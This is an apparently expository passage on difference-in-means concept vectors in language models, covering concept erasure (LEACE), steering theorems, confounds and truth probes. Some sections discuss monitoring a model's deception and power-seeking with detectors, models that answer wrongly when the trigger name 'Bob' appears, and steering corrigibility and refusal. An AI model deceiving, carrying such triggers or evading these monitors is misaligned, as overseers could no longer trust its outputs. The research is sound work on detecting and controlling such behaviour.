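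The proof assumes that the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. For any linear predictor, replacing each example's score with the average score of all examples with the same label then never raises the total loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is also the score of the group's average activation. If the two groups have the same average activation, every example now has the same score. This constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

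If the means differ, some linear predictor beats the constant guess. In logistic regression, for example, moving the weights slightly from zero towards the difference in means v = μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss. This is why the first training step in Im and Li's analysis points in that direction.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while two-thirds of the positive ones score 1 and the rest score −2. Both groups average 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies all the negatives and two-thirds of the positives correctly, which is 83% accuracy if the groups are equally large. The AUROC is 0.67, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by that measure when the averages are equal. Logistic regression would miss this threshold because its best weight is zero. So linear classifiers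 trained in the usual way fail when the averages are equal, but a direct search for a good threshold may still find one.

### LEACE and plain projection

Projecting out v makes the averages equal, because v is the only difference between them. Plain projection is therefore already enough for linear erasure. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a two-valued concept, both methods subtract a multiple of v, but they calculate the multiple differently:

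plain projection: x − [(v · x) / (v · v)] v

LEACE: x − [(w · (x − μ)) / (w · v)] v, where w = Σ⁻¹v

Here μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which must be invertible for this version of the formula. The vector w points in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, the classifier that Marks and Tegmark used for test examples from the same dataset. So LEACE uses a good detector to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference in means.

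Belrose and colleagues illustrate the advantage with four activations:

| Original activation | Concept | After plain projection | After LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | Present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | Absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second number is the first number plus 1 if the concept is present, and the first number minus 1 if it is absent. The difference in means is (0, 2), so plain projection sets the second number to zero. This also removes the part that came from the first number, which is unrelated to the concept. LEACE has w = (−2, 2), which measures the difference between the two numbers, so it removes only the 1 or −1. Both methods remove the concept completely, but the average squared change is 2 for plain projection and 1 for LEACE.

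Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that the two methods agree when the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and the methods' results can differ greatly. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while a method based on plain projection raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. If they had used only plain projection, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

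Unlike plain projection, LEACE can make an activation longer. At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by mixing in some plain projection where necessary.

### Why ten word pairs were not enough

The theorem explains why Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing left so much gender information behind. To hide gender from linear classifiers, a projection has to remove the difference in means for the words being classified. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a direction g from pairs such as she–he, then projected it out of words such as "nurse" and "surgeon". If the difference between the averages of the female-biased and male-biased words has a cosine of 0.8 with g, projecting out g leaves a difference 0.6 times as long, which a linear classifier can still use.

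Removing more directions helps only if together they contain the whole difference in means. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed the ten differences between the hand-picked pairs, a linear classifier could still recover gender, so those ten evidently did not contain it. The last step of the 2016 method, rescaling each vector to length 1, can also separate averages that the projection had made equal.

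Even the right direction doesn't guarantee a practical benefit. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations for short biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The typical gap between how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

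One possible reason is that women and men can have the same average overall but different averages within each profession. Suppose that along one direction, female nurses score 1 and male nurses −1, while female surgeons score −1 and male surgeons 1. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task.

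### The worst-case theorem

Someone who wants to steer a model usually doesn't know which weights its later layers use to read the concept. The model's version of the concept may also differ from the labels, since labels for truth, for example, may include human misconceptions. Belrose addressed this problem in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

The theorem assumes that the model reads the concept with some linear predictor, and that this predictor beats a constant guess on the researcher's labels. Its weights β must then have a positive dot product with the difference in means:

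β · v > 0

To see why, suppose that β · v is zero or negative. Then the positive group's average score is no higher than the negative group's. As before, replacing each score with its group's average can't raise the loss. Then replacing both group averages with the overall average can't raise it either, because the positive examples' scores go up or stay the same and the negative examples' scores go down or stay the same. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption.

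Adding v to an activation changes the score by β · v, so every such predictor moves the right way, whatever the input. No other direction has this guarantee. Take v = (1, 0) and weights β = (0.1, 5). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) adds 0.1 to the score. A step of length 1 along (0.8, −0.6), which is only 37 degrees away, changes it by

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.92

These weights can still predict better than a constant guess if the second number hardly varies in the data, because the large weight then adds little noise. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is almost the same as (1, −0.8), the best classifier's direction in the earlier example with correlated noise. A vector that is very good at detecting a concept can therefore move the output of a different predictor of that concept in the wrong direction.

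The general argument works the same way. If a steering direction has any component at right angles to v, some weights have a small positive dot product with v and a large negative one with that component. Belrose also proved that any weights with a positive dot product with v beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling, which may shrink the harmful effect but can't change its sign.

### How much does the theorem guarantee?

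The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but no minimum size. With weights of (0.001, 5), the same step along v would add only 0.001. The difference in means is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know the weights, but it can be much less effective than the best direction. If the researcher knew that the weights were (0.1, 5), the best direction would be along the weights themselves, where a step of length 1 adds about 5. A step of the same length along the difference in means adds 2% of that.

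Belrose offers the theorem as an explanation for Marks and Tegmark's success in changing a model's judgements of truth. It explains the result only partly, because it doesn't cover how far a vector moves the answers. In Marks and Tegmark's 13B model, the difference in means and the logistic regression vector both moved the answers in the right direction, but the difference in means moved them much further.

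The guarantee also applies to predictors that the researcher doesn't care about. If the positive film reviews in a contrast set are longer than the negative ones, a linear predictor of length can predict sentiment better than a constant guess. Steering along v then raises that predictor's output too.

The theorem uses the true averages, but a researcher has only estimates from a limited number of examples. In the example above, suppose the estimate of v is (1, −0.05) instead of (1, 0). Adding it changes the score by 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so this small error reverses the effect. The case is extreme because the second weight is 50 times the first, but a model with thousands of dimensions has many in which such errors can occur.

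The theorem's most serious limit is that it assumes a linear readout. If a later layer instead multiplies the two numbers in an activation, adding (1, 0) raises the product for (2, 3) from 6 to 9 but lowers it for (2, −3) from −6 to −9. Real transformers have many non-linear steps after the layer where a researcher adds the vector. The theorem is a good reason to try the difference in means first, but researchers still have to check what the model does.

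### The smallest change that steers

Another argument for the difference in means is how little it changes the activations. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) considers affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a fixed vector. Of the affine maps that give one group the same average as another, the one with the smallest average squared change simply adds the difference between the averages to every activation in the first group.

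In the film example, the negative reviews average (1, 3) and the positive ones (5, 3). Shifting both negative reviews by (4, 0) moves them a mean squared distance of 4² = 16. Shifting one by (8, 0) and leaving the other alone produces the same new average, but the mean squared distance is (64 + 0)/2 = 32. Uneven shifts that produce the same average always have a larger mean squared distance than equal ones.

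When the researcher knows every label, the difference in means v also gives the smallest edit that linearly erases the concept. Belrose showed in another post for EleutherAI that, with equally large groups, this edit subtracts half of v from each positive example and adds half of v to each negative one. But the edit depends on the label and can leave non-linear traces of it in the data. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

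Matching the averages also leaves the two groups with different spreads. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second map that matches the covariances too. With a single number per activation, it is easy to write down. If one group has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the target group has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the map is

x → 5 + 2(x − 1)

They proved that after this map, two members of the same group are on average as far apart as two members of different groups. This addresses Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words with the same gender bias stay close together. Because the proof only covers average distances, small neighbourhoods could still reveal gender. In practice, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender after the edit, which is what chance would give.

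The table shows the typical gender gap in recognising professions. The researchers retrained the profession classifier after each edit.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Matching averages | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariances lowered the gap in all three models and reduced accuracy by at most 1.6 points. In text generation, matching the averages cut the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2 Large from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances as well cut it to 9%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. The difference in means gives the smallest edit that equalises the averages, but matching the covariances too can work better.

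Gaintseva and colleagues extended the theory to replacing one concept with another. A simple method is to subtract twice the projection, which reflects the activation. If the concept direction is (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) becomes (−2, 1), but (−2, 1) also becomes (2, 1), so reflection also replaces the second concept with the first. When they used reflection to make the image generator SDXL draw motorcycles instead of horses, prompts for motorcycles produced horses. A version based on LEACE had the same problem.

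Their own method, MidSteer, measures the source concept much as LEACE does, removes it, and adds a matching amount of the target concept. It turned horses into motorcycles and left existing motorcycles unchanged. In a test on Llama 2 7B Chat, the strongest version of MidSteer lowered an average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and barely affected unrelated concepts. Plain steering at the same setting raised toxicity slightly and badly damaged the unrelated concepts. However, plain steering here meant subtracting five times the projection, so the comparison provides little evidence about adding a fixed vector.

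### Which results depend on the coordinates?

Park and colleagues showed that stretching a model's final activations doesn't change its predictions if the unembeddings are adjusted to compensate. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same is true of multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* classifies versions of the hypothesis by which of these changes they treat as making no difference.

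The difference in means v still points from one group average to the other after any such change of coordinates, because both averages change with the coordinates. The weights β change to compensate, so the dot product β · v stays the same and the worst-case theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Plain projection does depend on the coordinates. If v = (1, 1) and the activation is (2, 0), projecting out v gives (1, −1). Doubling the first number everywhere turns v into (2, 1) and the activation into (4, 0). Projecting out the new v gives (0.8, −1.6), and halving the first number to return to the old coordinates gives (0.4, −1.6). Both projections remove the linear trace of the concept, but they change the rest of the activation differently.

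LEACE gives the same result in both cases. Belrose and colleagues proved that its edit is the smallest under every inner product, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which one is right. This is a strong reason to prefer LEACE to plain projection for removing a concept while changing as little else as possible. Park and colleagues solve a related problem with an inner product based on variation among the unembeddings instead of the activations.

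### Erasing non-linear traces

LEACE removes only the information about a label that can be recovered with a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In the earlier recursive feature machine example, both groups averaged (0, 0), so LEACE would leave every activation unchanged, even though squaring an activation's first number gives its label without error.

One can apply a chosen non-linear transformation to the activations and then erase the concept linearly from the result, but this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the transformed numbers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimise a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the edited activations contain no information about the concept. They do this in small steps because a single large optimisation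 would probably destroy more useful information. They found that erasure did less damage in more capable models, which separate concepts better.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines several kinds of erasure. The fullest version of the method uses LEACE to equalise the averages, then removes the largest differences in covariance. It then trains a small neural network to find what remains of the concept, and shifts each activation to hide it. To do less damage to other concepts, it shifts activations only in directions in which nearby natural activations vary. In tests on text and images, the researchers report better results than Obliviator at the same limits on damage. They also note that Obliviator can change how many numbers an activation has, which prevents the edited activation from being put back into the model.

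In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns each activation x into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the concept's label. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is statistically independent of the label, then no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from z, and z keeps as much other information as any code without the concept could. To steer an activation, they give the decoder a different label.

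The proof assumes the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is false for gender and profession. Simai and colleagues found in simulations that small departures from this assumption did little harm, but they acknowledge that training on a finite dataset may not meet the theorem's conditions.

Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that nobody can reliably hide a concept from every non-linear classifier while preserving the other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical classifier would find it during training or testing. The 2026 proof doesn't refute this, because it assumes perfect training and doesn't show that training can achieve it. Researchers still have to test the edited activations with new classifiers, and one classifier can fail even when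 the concept is still present. On INLP's edited word vectors, for example, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network could still recover it.

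## What does a concept vector pick up besides its concept?

A difference in means picks up every property that is more common in one group of examples than in the other. If activations are sums of independent parts, simple algebra gives how much of each property it picks up.

Suppose an activation consists of a fixed starting point b, a part c if the concept is present, a part gⱼ for each other property j that the example has, and random noise. Property j occurs in a share pⱼ₊ of the positive examples and a share pⱼ₋ of the negative ones. With enough examples the noise averages out, which leaves

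μ₊ = b + c + Σ pⱼ₊ gⱼ

μ₋ = b + Σ pⱼ₋ gⱼ

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = c + Σ (pⱼ₊ − pⱼ₋) gⱼ

The concept vector contains everything the concept adds to an activation, plus what each other property adds, multiplied by the gap in that property's frequency between the two sets of examples. A property with such a gap is called a confound. Suppose 80% of the smiling faces in a set of photographs are women's, but only 50% of the other faces are. The gap is 0.3, so if smiling adds (4, 0) to an activation and being a woman adds (0, 5), the smile vector is (4, 1.5). Adding it to a man's face gives him a smile and moves him 30% of the way towards a woman's face.

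The two groups can also differ by chance. If half of all texts have some property and each group contains eight texts, the property's frequency typically differs by about 0.25 between the groups. With 128 texts in each group, the typical difference is 0.06.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as comforting and tormenting, from stories that language models had written. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors for the same pair, computed from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. A vector from a small sample can therefore detect its concept even though much of its direction comes from accidents of the sample.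 Vectors needed the most stories to stabilize when the two sides of a pair use similar words, as with truthfulness and lying, presumably because chance differences between the samples more easily outweigh a small difference between the concepts.

### Balancing the examples

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran into the gender problem with an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs. He used the same celebrity photographs as Larsen and colleagues. Women make up about 65% of the smiling faces and 52% of the others, so by the formula the smile vector includes 0.13 times the gender vector. As a result, removing a smile also made the face look more masculine.

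White's remedy was to copy photographs until men and women were equally common in both groups. Copying adds no information, but it changes how much each kind of photograph counts in the average. The balanced vector is

v = ½ (smiling women − other women) + ½ (smiling men − other men)

where each term is an average activation. Both differences compare people of the same gender, so gender cancels.

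Balancing the examples also works for properties that naturally occur together. In these photographs, 75% of smiling people and 23% of the others have an open mouth, so a smile vector computed without balancing contains about half of the open-mouth vector. After balancing, White could change the smile and the mouth separately.

Balancing fails when the confound has no label. White wanted a vector that would sharpen blurry images, but the one he computed from the dataset's blur labels also made them brighter. He concluded that the labellers had been more likely to call dark photographs blurry. The dataset has no brightness label, so he couldn't balance for brightness. Instead he blurred a large set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the average of the originals from the average of the blurred copies. Each photograph appeared in both groups, so brightness cancelled out without a label.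 This works well for blur, but there is no comparable filter that makes an honest text dishonest and changes nothing else.

Rare combinations are another obstacle. Balancing four yes-or-no properties requires examples of 16 combinations, and balancing ten requires 1,024. In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) generated a million faces to get balanced samples of 1,000. When a combination ran out, they skipped it or reused its examples, and the vectors got worse only gradually. Reusing examples can't help if a combination never occurs.

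They also measured what each vector changed besides its target. The table shows how far a vector for glasses moved a classifier's scores for three properties. Positive numbers mean a shift towards wearing glasses, being male and being younger.

| How the glasses vector was made | Glasses | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbalanced examples | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Unbalanced, other vectors projected out | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
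| Balanced examples | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The unbalanced vector changed gender almost as much as it changed glasses, because most of the faces with glasses were older men. Balancing removed most of this side effect and weakened the vector less than projecting out the other properties did. However, the unbalanced vectors came from a trained linear classifier and the balanced ones from a difference in means, so the change of method may explain part of the improvement.

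The same image classifier supplied the labels for balancing and the scores in the table, so its errors could affect both. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) similarly warns that a biased detector can leave biases in the dataset it was meant to balance.

If the model stores smiling and gender along overlapping directions, as with sentiment and formality in the earlier example, gender affects the score along a correct smile vector even when the examples are perfectly balanced.

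### A false alarm about a gun

Confounds are harder to see in text than in faces. Zou and colleagues ran detectors for immorality and power-seeking on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. Both detectors responded when the model considered threatening children with a gun for money, but the immorality detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour and the detector may not reliably track intent.

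Making guns equally common in both groups might not have prevented the false alarm. To monitor a model's own inclinations, Zou and colleagues preferred their function vectors, which use the same response in both groups, so guns are equally common in each. But an instruction to play an immoral character may itself shift the activations towards violence, and the vector would include that shift whatever the responses were about. Zou and colleagues report the false alarm without giving a rate, so we know that the problem occurs but not how often.

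### Truth and the word "not"

In tests by Poulis and colleagues, the early-layer probes that failed on negated statements may have detected whether a city and a country belong together. The two belong together in every true affirmative statement and in no false one, which is a frequency gap of 1, and collecting more statements of the same kind won't reduce it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained truth detectors on LLaMA 30B's activations for affirmative statements. The detectors were 81% to 83% accurate on affirmative statements about science, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein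 and Herrmann concluded that the detectors had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. The detectors were small neural networks, so the problem isn't limited to the difference in means.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that models do have a general truth direction, but that affirmative statements alone mix it with a second one. They approximate the activation for a statement as

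a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic and sentence type, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

With affirmative statements only, p is always 1 and the difference in means is 2(t_G + t_P). The true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Whether the affirmative vector ranks the negated statements correctly depends on the sign of

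(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the ranking is reversed. For example, let t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. Along (1, 2), a true affirmative statement scores 5 and a false one −5, but a true negated statement scores −3 and a false one 3. This would explain why a detector can do worse than chance.

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels and the difference in means is 2t_G. Balancing the examples this way is White's remedy, applied here to negation. Bürger and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 3 8B with statements about six topics. Their estimate of t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated them in German translations and in sentences with "and" or "or".

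A plain difference in means from the balanced set was 92.2% accurate on topics left out of training, slightly below logistic regression at 94.6%. But it did better than logistic regression, at 90.5% against 79%, on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies from role-played scenarios, such as one where an estate agent hides a termite problem. Bürger and colleagues' method, which also adjusts for whether a statement is negated, reached 93.8% on these replies.

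This convincingly answers the negation problem, but balancing for negation removes only that confound. After Bürger and colleagues projected out both t_G and t_P, a new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities. It failed on other topics, so it had picked up something correlated with truth only in statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues accept that other kinds of statement may reveal further directions. Their set also isn't balanced for formatting instructions, which reversed an honesty vector's scores in a later test.

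### Changing the prompt format

Under the formula, anything identical in both groups should cancel out, including the text around the examples. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by presenting the same stories in five ways: as plain text, after a description that named both concepts, as a user's message, as the model's reply to "Generate a short story", and as its reply to a detailed request that named both concepts. They averaged activations over only the story's tokens, leaving out the first 50.

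The average cosine between vectors from two formats ranged from 0.897 to 0.983 across three model families, and Scherbakov and colleagues call the vectors almost identical. A cosine of 0.9 is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. But it corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is 44% of that vector's length. The lowest figures come from comparing a model trained only to predict text with its chat version, so they also reflect a change of model. Within the chat versions, the median agreement between formats was 0.944 to 0.965.

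More stories wouldn't remove this difference between formats. Vectors computed from two separate halves of the stories in the same format had a cosine above 0.99, and the concepts that needed many stories were not the ones whose vectors changed with the format. The changes also followed a common pattern. Their ten main components accounted for 71% to 75% of their total size, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if each concept's vector had moved in its own random direction.

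Scherbakov and colleagues also found that a concept's vector shifts in a similar direction under two different changes of format, with an average cosine between the two shifts of 0.47 to 0.59. This is weaker evidence than it looks if both changes start from the same format, because two shifts from a common starting point have a cosine of about 0.5 even when the three vectors differ from one another at random. The ten components are therefore better evidence that the change is a shared shift.

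Their explanation is that a new format changes the text's register (its style and level of formality), and that directions related to register rotate with it. Some of the results fit this explanation. The most sensitive pairs included verbosity versus terseness and mentioning one's training versus avoiding the subject, while comforting versus tormenting and violence versus safety barely rotated. But formality versus casualness, the clearest example of register, was among the six most stable pairs. The sensitive pairs mostly concern how a model reasons and presents an answer, so the shift may depend more on the role of answering a request than on style in general.

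Either way, the shift shows that the parts of an activation are not fully independent, because the format changes the concept's part even though it is the same on both sides of the contrast. A researcher who wants to monitor chat replies should therefore compute the vector from chat replies, or at least test it on them.

### Opposite or neutral text

A researcher also has to decide what the concept should be compared with. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, give the example of "This film is wonderful". Comparing it with "This film is awful" contrasts two opinions, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts an opinion with none. The two vectors are

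opposite: μ₊ − μ₋

neutral: μ₊ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the average activation for neutral text.

Suppose the first number in an activation stands for how favourable a text is and the second for how opinionated it is. Positive reviews average (2, 3), negative reviews (−2, 3) and neutral sentences (0, 0). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives (4, 0), which contains only favourability. Subtracting the neutral average instead gives (2, 3), which contains more opinion than favourability. If texts are scored by their dot product with (2, 3), a typical negative review scores 5 and a typical neutral sentence 0, so a detector using this vector would rate "This film is awful" as more positive than "This film lasts two hours".

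Neutral text is still the right reference when testing whether a text expresses any opinion, or when the concept has no natural opposite. An opposite also adds its own content to the vector. For example, a vector that contrasts calm text with anxious text can't show whether a text has become calmer or less anxious.

The emotion vectors for Claude used another reference, the average over all the emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for calm mostly measures pleasantness, and its meaning shifts whenever someone changes the list of emotions. They prefer a named opposite, such as anxious. That keeps the comparison's meaning stable, but the vector still picks up pleasantness because anxiety is unpleasant. To separate calm from pleasantness, the reference should be something pleasant but not calm, such as excitement.

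Using positive examples alone doesn't avoid the choice. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much of the difference in means for sentiment lay within the ten main directions of variation in Gemma's activations. With positive and negative examples together, at least 95% of it did. With only one kind of example, about 10% did, because what separates two groups hardly varies within either of them.

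### How to check for confounds

The most direct check is to score examples that have a suspected confound but lack the concept. For an immorality vector, these could be harmless sentences about hunting rifles and starting pistols. For a vector meant for editing, the corresponding check is to see what else it changes, as in the table for the glasses vector.

Neutral text about the same topics can control for topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted some sets of directions to sentences expressing a sentiment or political leaning, and others to an equal number of neutral sentences on the same topics. The directions from the opinionated sentences captured more of the contrast in all 40 settings they tried, so shared topics can't explain the whole result.

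Another check is to compute the vector without one kind of data and then test it on that kind. Scherbakov and colleagues left out the stories in one language, in one genre, or by one of the two language models that wrote them. The table gives the range of medians across three models. The last column compares the vector with one computed only from the stories left out.

| Left out | AUROC on the stories left out | Cosine between the two vectors |
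| --- | --- | --- |
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Near-perfect transfer rules out a confound that exists only in Spanish or only in diaries. But all the stories came from language models following similar instructions, so they may share a confound that transfer can't rule out. The source of the text may matter for lie detectors too. Anthropic describes the hypothesis that detectors learn the wrong features when trained on lies that the model didn't produce itself.

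Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also searched real chats and web pages. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection and had another language model judge whether the marked passages expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example, and about 99% had at least 16. This shows that the vectors detect real instances of their concepts, but with hundreds of candidates per pair, a vector could reach 16 even if most of its high-scoring texts didn't express the concept.

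The cosines in the table show that vectors from different writers' stories point about 30 degrees apart, yet each vector classifies the other writer's stories almost perfectly. Transfer tests are therefore limited in another way, because accuracy on new data can show that a vector contains the concept but not that it contains little else.

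## Does a vector that detects a concept also control it?

A detector only has to correlate with its concept. A *causal handle* is a direction that, when changed, changes the intended behaviour in the intended way. Someone who says that a vector controls a concept may be making any of three claims:

- Adding the vector changes the behaviour.
- Removing the component along the vector removes the behaviour.
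- The model itself uses that component to produce the behaviour when nobody interferes.

A tiny network shows how these come apart. It should output x, which is 1 for pleasant scenarios and −1 for unpleasant ones. Its activation is (x, x, 0), and its last layer computes

output = second number + 2 × third number

| Number in the activation | Detects pleasantness? | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of setting it to 0 |
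| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (x) | Perfectly | None | None |
| Second (x) | Perfectly | Output rises by 1 | Output is always 0 |
| Third (0) | Not at all | Output rises by 2 | None |

The first number detects the concept perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Changing the third has the strongest effect, although the network never uses it. Only the second satisfies all three claims.

Removal can also mislead. Suppose the network instead output "pleasant" whenever the sum of the first two numbers was positive. Setting either number to zero would then leave every output unchanged, although the network uses both.

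### Detecting and changing utility

Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility in LLaMA-2-Chat 13B. They used pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and tested each direction in three ways.

The detection test measured how often the vector picked out the more pleasant scenario. The control test cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier scored both continuations, and the vector succeeded if adding it produced the higher score. The necessity test projected out its direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

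Logistic regression detected utility most accurately, but its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. One likely reason is that a classifier tilts away from the difference in means to cancel correlated noise. A "prompt difference", computed from contrasting prompts, detected utility well and also changed the continuations, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The model may have held the same information along other directions, as the network with two copies of x did. Directions from PCA and from k-means clusters had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall.

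The control test is limited because sentiment is only a proxy for utility. "The surgeon told me grimly that she had saved my leg" describes a good outcome in a gloomy tone. A vector that only made the model's prose more cheerful would pass the test without changing how good the described events were. The logistic regression vector may also have failed partly because it was short, as in the case Im and Li plotted. The test also covered only one concept in one model. Still, the most accurate detector was nearly useless for control, so choosing a steering vector by its detection accuracy may produce poor results.

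### Truth directions and quirky models

Marks and Tegmark's truth vectors showed a similar gap between detection and control in the 13B model, though hardly any in the 70B model. Their measure of control compares how strongly a model prefers the answer "true" to the answer "false". Suppose the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. A vector that moves the false statements 77% of the way, as the difference in means did in the smaller model, brings their average to

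−0.6 + 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.32

so the model now leans towards calling them true. The logistic regression vector would bring the average only to −0.44.

These experiments support the claim that adding the vector changes the model's judgement. They don't show that the model normally relies on the vector, or that removing it would stop the model from judging truth. Researchers have also found that a single direction can affect whether a model refuses a request.

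A probe can also detect information that doesn't determine the model's output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models, which had learned to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Because the mistakes depended on the name, the researchers could train a linear probe on prompts that the model answered truthfully and test it on prompts that it didn't. Their probes recovered the right answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong.

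An early version of the study found that a difference-in-means classifier generalised best, but in the later version the best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. For example, if the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in untruthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would mean an AUROC of 0.86. The study therefore no longer supports a general preference for the difference in means as a detector.

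The probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually tracked the correct answer, whatever answer the model gave. Lie detection requires this independence. But the direction can't determine the model's answer by itself, or the "Bob" answers would be correct. The model might still use the direction, for example by computing the correct answer and then altering it. In that case, pushing the activations along the truth direction could change the answer in an unintended way.

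### Vectors that work backwards

Some vectors detect a concept but suppress it when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), Torop, Masoomi and Dy looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness.

The researchers computed a difference in means for the output of each attention head and kept the heads that detected the concept with an AUROC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness). Then they steered each head separately, at more than 40 strengths, and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They discarded strengths that produced more invalid answers or made the model choose the same option over 80% of the time.

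All 15 combinations of model and concept had some vectors with the opposite of the intended effect. One vector detected wealth-seeking in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers and subtracting it increased them. The effect held on average across questions, so a few odd inputs can't account for it.

The experiment doesn't show how common inversion is, because Torop and colleagues chose equal numbers of inverted and ordinary vectors. They took the three strongest of each kind for each combination, which gave 45 of each. But they checked the selected vectors on new questions, so the inversions aren't just the result of picking extreme scores.

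A simple example shows how a good detector can work backwards. Suppose two heads each output x, and a later layer computes

2 × first head − second head = x

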